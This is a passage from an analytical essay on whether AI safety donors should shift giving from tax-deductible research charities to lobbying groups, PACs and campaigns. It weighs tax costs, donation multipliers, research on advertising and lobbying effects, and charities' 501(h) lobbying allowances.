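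Donors could now fund election work through the new committees, and the industry's spending motivated them to do so. Public concern about AI was also growing. Public First Action raised $20 million in ten days, which is the clearest evidence that events can affect giving more than its after-tax cost does, because tax rules did not change in those ten days and donors' wealth probably changed little.

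Growing wealth could still explain part of the increase over the whole cycle. Anthropic employees sold about $5 billion of shares for themselves early in 2026, and those who expect to become rich may give more even before they can sell the rest of their shares. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects windfalls from AI companies' stock market listings to bring much more money into AI politics.

Donors might have given even more with a deduction, so the surge does not show that price is irrelevant. No study gives a reliable price elasticity for American political gifts. If it were −0.6, like the estimate for charitable giving after the 2017 tax law, a deduction saving donors 35 percent would raise each $10 million in gifts to super PACs to about $13 million. It would increase hard-money gifts by less. At least half of the gifts that Transformer traced to Anthropic staff had already reached the limit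 for one election, so a deduction could only have encouraged those donors to support more candidates.

The surge also did not remove the tilt toward research. The $48 million covers a whole election cycle, yet it equals less than 3 percent of the $1.85 billion that the field's main grantmakers expected to give in 2026. Donors may have funded their political gifts by giving less to charity or by spending less on themselves, but the election records do not show which.

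Anthropic's $40 million is weak evidence of how individuals respond to the price of giving, because a company can gain commercially from regulation it helps to shape or from a reputation for responsibility. White told Michigan Public that the fight between the two networks "mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Anthropic denies that the policies it supports are for its own benefit, pointing out that they would bring it more scrutiny.

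The tax comparison is also different for a company. It can sometimes deduct part of its dues to a 501(c)(4) group, and it gains little from any deduction if it has little taxable profit. Anthropic could have paid a charity to do much of the public education it wanted, but a charity could not have lobbied as freely as Public First Action.

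## What moving money to non-deductible groups would change

The main argument for moving money is that individuals can pay for lobbying and most institutions cannot. Eevee, the forum user who asked which lobbying groups to support, gave this as the reason individuals should generally prefer them. On this view, an individual's dollar can do more good at a lobbying group than at a research charity even if the lobbying group is no better run.

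The forum post that urges donors to stop funding safety research also argues that AI companies can ignore a new safety technique if it slows them down or cuts their profits, but a law could make all of them use it. Laws could also slow AI development and give researchers more time. The post cites the GAIN AI Act as an example of what happens when industry faces little opposition. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of the annual defense bill, Nvidia lobbied against it, and congressional negotiators dropped it from the final version.

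The post therefore recommends the equal-cost gift ($658,750 in the $1 million example), which is the better choice if each dollar of it does at least 1.52 times as much good as a deductible dollar. Several people who advise political donors have published estimates well above 1.52.

### Quirk's multipliers

Lincoln Quirk's forum post starts with a dollar donated to a charity for a political purpose. It then multiplies the dollar's value by a factor for each step toward an early gift to a candidate. The last column below gives a rough range for each factor, based on Quirk's remarks and the tax calculations for top-bracket donors.

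| Step | Quirk's factor | Basis | Rough range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up the deduction | 0.75 | Tax rules, at a 25% rate | 0.66–0.75 |
| 501(c)(4) group instead of a charity | 1.5 | Guess at how much groups value money they can lobby with | 1.2–2 |
| PAC instead of a 501(c)(4) group | 2 | Guess | 1–2.5 |
| Campaign instead of a PAC | 2 | Advertising prices and a guess at how much goes on advertising | 1.45–2.5 |
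| Early gift instead of a late one | 3 | Opinions of people who work in politics | 2–3.3 |
| Product | 13.5 | | 2.3–31 |

Only the first factor comes directly from law. The fourth depends partly on campaigns paying less than PACs for advertising, but campaigns also buy things that cost PACs the same. Quirk has heard that about 75 percent of campaign money goes to advertising. If a PAC pays double for advertising, it needs $1.75 to buy what a campaign gets for $1. If advertising is 45 percent of the budget, the PAC needs $1.45.

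The other factors are opinions. Quirk suspects that some organizations value a 501(c)(4) dollar at more than twice a charitable one and others at 1.2 to 1.5 times. For the step to a PAC, Quirk cites a factor of 2.5 suggested by the Movement Voter Project, which was urging people to give to PACs to oppose Donald Trump. An AI safety donor who wants Congress to pass a particular bill might see no advantage in a PAC. The factor for early giving draws on one person who would rather have $3,000 in October 2025 than $10,000 the following summer.

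Multiplying the factors probably overstates the result. The factor of 3 compares early gifts with late ones, but the other factors aren't tied to when the donor gives. If they describe an average gift, and half of all money arrives early, then an early gift is worth 1.5 times the average (3 divided by 2). That alone cuts the product from 13.5 to 6.75. Some of the advantages also can't be combined, because a campaign that spends an early gift on hiring staff can't use the same money for cheap advertising in the last weeks.

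Quirk compares ways of achieving a political goal, so the 13.5 figure does not mean that a campaign gift does 13.5 times as much good as a gift for technical research. To compare those two gifts, a donor would first have to decide how much good charitable political work does compared with research.

### Estimates from AI safety donors' advisers

Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises AI safety donors, wrote in reply to Eevee that some gifts to politicians and PACs seemed five times as valuable as gifts to the best 501(c)(4) groups. He gave no calculation. Quirk's two factors for the same steps multiply to 4, or 12 with early giving, so the two estimates are roughly compatible. But both could reflect the same opinions among political professionals.

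Eric Neyman, who also evaluates political donations for the field, estimated in late 2025 that an immediate gift to Alex Bores's campaign for Congress would do about 25 times as much good as a gift to a standard AI safety charity, and that waiting until January would cut the campaign gift's value nearly in half.

Neyman did publish a model for this estimate, but such figures can change quickly. In October 2025 the model implied that a $3,500 gift raised Bores's chance of winning by about 0.04 percentage points. *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (Neyman, 2026) put the figure at a little over 0.01 points by April 2026. Gifts could no longer help the campaign look strong early on, and other donors had put much more money into the race than Neyman expected. The same gift would now add about five votes instead of 12. Neyman still thought the campaign was the best opportunity available, partly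 because a victory would reassure other politicians who were afraid to support AI safety.

Bores lost, but this is weak evidence about whether the estimate was right, since Neyman gave him only a 30 percent chance of winning in April. The change between October and April is more informative. A multiplier for one candidate at one time does not apply to every political gift, and it can shrink as other donors follow the same advice.

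### What campaign advertising achieves

*Epistemic Spot Check*, a review of Neyman's model, explains that the model assumes donations help a candidate mainly by paying for advertising. The best evidence on that step comes from *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022), which covers more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018, from president down to state treasurer.

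Campaigns may advertise most where they already expect to do well, which would make advertising look more effective than it is. To account for this, Sides and colleagues compared changes in the vote within the same county over several elections, and compared neighboring counties in the same state that belonged to different television markets. In both cases, they measured how the vote changed when one party ran more advertisements than the other in the last two months.

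The effects of advertising were small, but larger in less prominent races. An advantage of 100 airings added about 0.02 percentage points to a candidate's share of the vote in a presidential race, 0.04 to 0.06 points in a Senate race, 0.08 to 0.09 points in a House race and about 0.35 points in a race for state treasurer. Surveys suggest this is because many voters know little about the candidates in less prominent races, so an advertisement is more likely to change their minds. Sides and colleagues put the cost of an extra vote at about $365 for president, $200 for the Senate and $125 for governor. At that price, a $2 million advantage in a Senate race would gain about 10,000 votes, enough to decide a few recent contests.

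An AI safety donor would probably pay more than that. Neyman's April figure works out to $700 a vote, in a crowded primary in an expensive city. Sides and colleagues studied only general elections, and they measured the effect of an advantage over the other side. If a safety group spends $2 million and its opponent matches it, the advantage disappears. Leading the Future finished the 2026 campaign with more than $20 million in the bank, so it could have matched a lot of extra spending.

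Advertising can also influence politicians without changing who wins an election. Neyman thinks Leading the Future's first $2.5 million of attacks on Bores improved his chances by attracting favorable press coverage. But Neyman's contacts in Washington said members of Congress were being advised to avoid pro-safety positions for fear of similar attacks. Safety groups might protect members who take those positions just by being known to have money. No study of election votes would detect that benefit, and the only evidence for it here is secondhand.

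### What lobbying achieves

Experiments on lobbying have been less encouraging. For *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) persuaded three working lobbyists to give their information to randomly chosen state legislators. In the first of four experiments, a veterans' advocate briefed legislators in person on randomly chosen bills, while a nonpartisan legislative staffer gave other legislators the same information.

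| Source of the briefing | Share of bills that legislators cosponsored |
|---|---|
| None | 16.3% |
| Advocate | 13.5% |
| Legislative staffer | 26.7% |

The staffer seemed to have a large effect, but by chance the staffer's briefings covered more of the popular bills. After adjusting for this, Camp and colleagues estimated an effect of 4 percentage points, not statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimate for the advocate was slightly negative. In the other three experiments, lobbyists for colleges emailed or mailed research to about 200 legislators and asked them to tweet their support, also with no detectable effect.

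These experiments tested one of the weaker forms of lobbying, in which most of the contact was by email and the bills were already written. Lobbyists may have more influence when they help draft a bill or persuade a committee chair to take it up. Camp and colleagues also cite an experiment by other researchers in which lobbying legislators' staff raised public support for a budget item by 12 points, but only when the lobbyist took the staff to dinner. Their own results are still a reason not to judge a lobbying group by how many meetings it holds or briefings it sends.

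*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang 2015) tracks 538 energy proposals through Congress in 2007 and 2008. Disclosure reports do not show how much a company spent on each proposal, so Kang inferred it from a model in which companies lobby until another dollar would no longer pay for itself. On average, lobbying changed a proposal's chance of becoming law by 0.05 percentage points. Even with no opposing lobbying, a group would have to spend at least $3 million to change the chance by 1.2 percentage points.

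Lobbying still earned companies an average return of 137 to 152 percent, because a typical proposal was worth more than $500 million to them. By the same reasoning, if a safety donor paid Kang's price of $3 million to raise a law's chance of passing by 1.2 percentage points, the money would be well spent only if the law would do as much good as $250 million spent in other ways. A donor who thinks the law would noticeably reduce the risk of catastrophe could easily value it that highly, but one who expects it to be weak, or expects companies to evade it, might not.

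Lobbying on a single important bill can be far more effective than lobbying on Kang's average proposal. emLab's *The social cost of political lobbying around climate policy* describes a study of the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have limited US carbon emissions and failed in 2010. Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode used stock prices to estimate which companies investors expected to gain or lose from the bill, and compared these estimates with each company's lobbying spending. Overall, lobbying reduced the bill's chance of passing by 13 percentage points, because companies that expected to lose lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain.

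That result is bad news for safety groups that want Congress to license AI systems or require tests, because they would be in the same position as Waxman-Markey's supporters. They may do better defending existing rules, for example by opposing a national law that would override state AI laws. Meng and Rode also found diminishing returns, so another dollar may achieve more for a small safety group than for a technology company that already spends millions.

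### Redirecting $10 million

Suppose ten donors each earn $5 million and had planned to give $1 million in cash to research charities, but instead make gifts to 501(c)(4) groups that cost them the same after tax. The table shows the result, along with the result if they had planned to give stock with a basis of zero that they would otherwise have sold. It covers only federal tax and assumes no employer match.

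| | Cash | Stock |
|---|---|---|
| Research charities | −$10.0 million | −$10.0 million |
| 501(c)(4) groups | +$6.6 million | +$5.5 million |
| US Treasury | +$3.4 million | +$4.5 million |
| Donors, after tax | No change | No change |

Through the deduction, the Treasury would have paid for about a third of the cash gifts to research. When the donors give up the deduction, the Treasury keeps that money and AI safety as a whole has $3.4 million less.

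A $10 million loss would be small relative to total research funding. It is about 2 percent of the roughly $425 million to $526 million that technical research, fieldbuilding and similar work received in 2025, and about half a percent of the $1.85 billion that the grantmakers listed by Manifund expected to give in 2026. The effect on a particular charity could be larger. For example, a grantee that caps Coefficient Giving's share of its budget at half might have to turn down a dollar from Coefficient for each private dollar it loses.

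Advocacy funding would change much more. The 501(c)(4) groups received an estimated $6 million to $23 million in 2025, so another $6.6 million would increase their funding by 29 to 110 percent. Public First Action has since made the sector much larger. It alone had raised $80 million by June 2026, and $6.6 million would be 8 percent of that.

The three safety groups with known lobbying figures spent between $1.4 million and $2.1 million on lobbying in 2025. If the whole $6.6 million went to lobbying, their total would rise to between $8 million and $8.7 million. The industry would still spend eight or nine times as much by the narrower count, which covers eight technology companies, and 15 or 16 times as much by the broader count. In practice the gap would shrink by less, because lobbying groups also spend money on policy analysis, communications and administration.

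At Kang's price, spending $6.6 million on one proposal would raise its chance of becoming law by at most about 2.6 percentage points. That assumes the effect grows in proportion to spending, which is doubtful because Meng and Rode found diminishing returns.

### Whether the groups could use the money

The groups' own statements suggest they could use some of the money. According to the list Eevee reproduced in October 2025, the Secure AI Project was raising money for both 2026 and 2027 and especially wanted more individual donors, to show that it had broad support. Stein-Perlman still favored giving to the AI Policy Network after it had covered most of its 2026 budget. Americans for Responsible Innovation already had large grants, and the Future of Life Institute had made little effort to raise money since a very large gift from the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin. The list gives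 no amounts and is now more than a year old.

The AI Policy Institute, a similar organization, is a charity that polls Americans about AI and briefs policymakers. It put its basic budget for 2026 at $3.87 million, with about 55 percent for core staff and 25 percent for polling, research and events. The redirected money could pay for one and a half organizations of that size for a year, or give four smaller groups about $1.6 million each.

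Hiring is probably a tighter limit. At $250,000 per position, $6.6 million would pay for 26 advocates for a year, nearly half as many as Jason Green-Lowe, formerly of the Center for AI Policy, counted in the whole country in 2025. He wrote that most advocates have at least ten years of experience and that newcomers have few ways in. But a commenter on the forum post who had lobbied in Britain for five or six years had found only one or two suitable openings. There may be more capable people outside the field than its funders realize.

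Americans for Responsible Innovation increased its income by $4.7 million in one year, so rapid growth is possible, but it is also risky. The Center for AI Policy hired too quickly in 2024 and could not replace its donors in 2025. The ten donors could reduce that risk by spreading the $6.6 million over three years. This would pay for about nine advocates at a time and let the groups offer them more secure jobs.

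### Caps, disclosure and other limits

The law sets the tightest limits on the most valuable gifts in Quirk's chain. At $7,000 per candidate, each of the ten donors would have to support 94 candidates to give away $658,750. In some races, a donor can't usefully give even the full $7,000. Half of it is for the general election, and Neyman pointed out that Bores could not spend that half on his primary, the only competitive contest in his district. A donor who gave the maximum to five candidates would use 5 percent of the money. The rest would have to go to PACs or 501(c)(4) groups, where the multipliers are lower.

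Campaign donations also put the donor's name on a public record. *Considerations around career costs of political donations* estimates that giving more than $10,000 to Democrats currently makes it about 20 percent harder to get an ordinary civil service job. The government cannot legally consider donations when filling these jobs, and most technical roles seem unaffected. The risk is greater for the roughly 4,000 political appointees, whom each administration chooses partly for loyalty. The post repeats a story in which a $25 donation to Hillary Clinton years earlier kept someone out of a fairly important position.

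The 20 percent figure is an informed guess by the post's author, a technical researcher who consulted about seven people in policy. The author advises most people who seriously want a policy career not to give to candidates, but says technical researchers who are unlikely to enter government usually can. The author also advises against giving to both parties to look neutral, because officials may still object to gifts to the other side.

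A gift to a 501(c)(4) group avoids most of this risk, because the public normally does not learn the donor's name. According to the post, gifts to such groups are less than a fifth as effective as direct gifts at helping a candidate, but that matters little to a donor who wants to fund lobbying. Donor privacy has a downside for voters, though. Transformer accepts that a group that holds events or runs polls may not have much need to name its donors, but objects when the group passes money to super PACs, which would otherwise have to disclose where the money came from.

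Donors with an employer match lose more by moving their money, unless they still give enough to charity to collect the full match. Foreign nationals without permanent residence cannot give to campaigns or PACs, but they can support a 501(c)(4) group's lobbying. Restricted money cannot move, so the scenario depends on donors who have not yet given. Grantmakers' totals don't show how many such donors there are.

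### Backfire, partisanship and lost research

If lobbying produces a bad law, such as a poorly designed licensing system, that law might last for decades and protect large companies from competitors without making AI safer. The former Center for AI Policy employee suggested writing an expiry date into such laws, so that they would lapse unless Congress renewed them. That would limit the damage, but it would also give the industry regular chances to lobby against renewing good laws. Donors can reduce the risk of bad laws more directly by favoring groups that publish their draft bills and accept technical criticism.

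Campaign spending can also backfire. If attacks by an industry super PAC won sympathy for Bores, attacks by a safety super PAC could do the same for the candidates it opposes. A commenter on Neyman's update first proposed that Coefficient Giving support Bores through a super PAC, then became less sure because the funder's involvement might turn critics of the AI industry against him.

Some people also worry that AI safety will become one party's cause, as climate policy did. Advocates reply that politicians will argue about AI whatever safety donors do, so staying out would leave the industry and existing partisans to shape the debate. This is a good argument for bipartisan lobbying but a weaker one for election spending, which has to help one candidate defeat another. Supporting candidates in both parties helps only if some from each party win, and four of the five Republicans that Public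 First backed in the 2026 general election lost.

The most direct objection to this scenario is the loss of research. A law that requires companies to test their models is of little use without tests that work, and lobbyists need evidence to persuade anyone. The usual reply is that large funders can easily replace $10 million, and they do seem eager to spend. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving invited founders to propose new safety organizations and offered some of them $20 million to more than $200 million, according to Manifund.

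That reply is more convincing for established charities than for unusual or very new ones, which large funders may overlook. A donor would do more harm by withdrawing from a small research group that nobody else will fund than from one with a large grant from Coefficient. The argument for moving money is therefore strongest for gifts to well-known research charities, and it is weaker if large funders start paying for lobbying or many individuals follow the same advice.

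### Lobbying through charities

Donors can also pay for more lobbying without giving up the deduction, because public charities can lobby up to their legal allowance. With a budget of $3.87 million, the AI Policy Institute could spend up to $343,500 on lobbying under section 501(h). That is more than the $310,000 that the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund spent in 2025.

Large research charities have bigger allowances. Coefficient's grants to Redwood Research and Epoch AI come to about $35 million and $23 million a year, enough for each to reach the $1 million cap on lobbying. FAR.AI's grant, if it covers three years, would support an allowance of about $630,000. If all four organizations are public charities and choose the 501(h) test, they could together spend almost $3 million a year on lobbying, more than the three main safety lobbying groups together spent in 2025.

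A charity's lobbying allowance depends on its total spending, whoever provides the money. A charity that spends $10 million a year on research can therefore use a new unrestricted gift almost entirely for lobbying, up to about $650,000. Ten such charities with unused allowances could together spend $6.5 million on lobbying. The table compares this with the earlier scenario. In every row, the ten donors pay $6.6 million after tax.

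| Use of the gifts | Groups receive | Most they could spend on lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(4) groups | $6.6 million | $6.6 million |
| Ten charities that already spend $10 million each and do not lobby | $10 million | About $7 million |
| Twenty new charities that spend $500,000 each | $10 million | $2 million |
| One new charity that spends $10 million | $10 million | $650,000 |

The figure in the second row is slightly above $6.5 million because the gifts raise each charity's spending to $11 million and its lobbying allowance to $700,000. In theory, this option pays for more lobbying than the 501(c)(4) groups could do and leaves $3 million for research. Donors would also keep their employer matches.

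Restricted money can also help through general support grants. Even a foundation's grant for a specific research project raises the charity's total spending, which increases the amount it may spend on lobbying from other donors' gifts.

Research charities may be difficult to persuade to lobby. Many have no lobbyists, and some may worry that taking sides on a bill would make their research look less neutral. A donor who makes an unrestricted gift cannot be sure the charity will spend it on lobbying. Charities must also stay within the tighter limit on grassroots lobbying and cannot do election work, so a donor who wants a large public campaign for a bill, or wants to help a candidate win, still needs a 501(c)(4) group or a political committee.

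Charities are the better choice for donors who want mostly policy research, public education and work with government agencies, because their gift is about 52 percent larger for the same personal cost.
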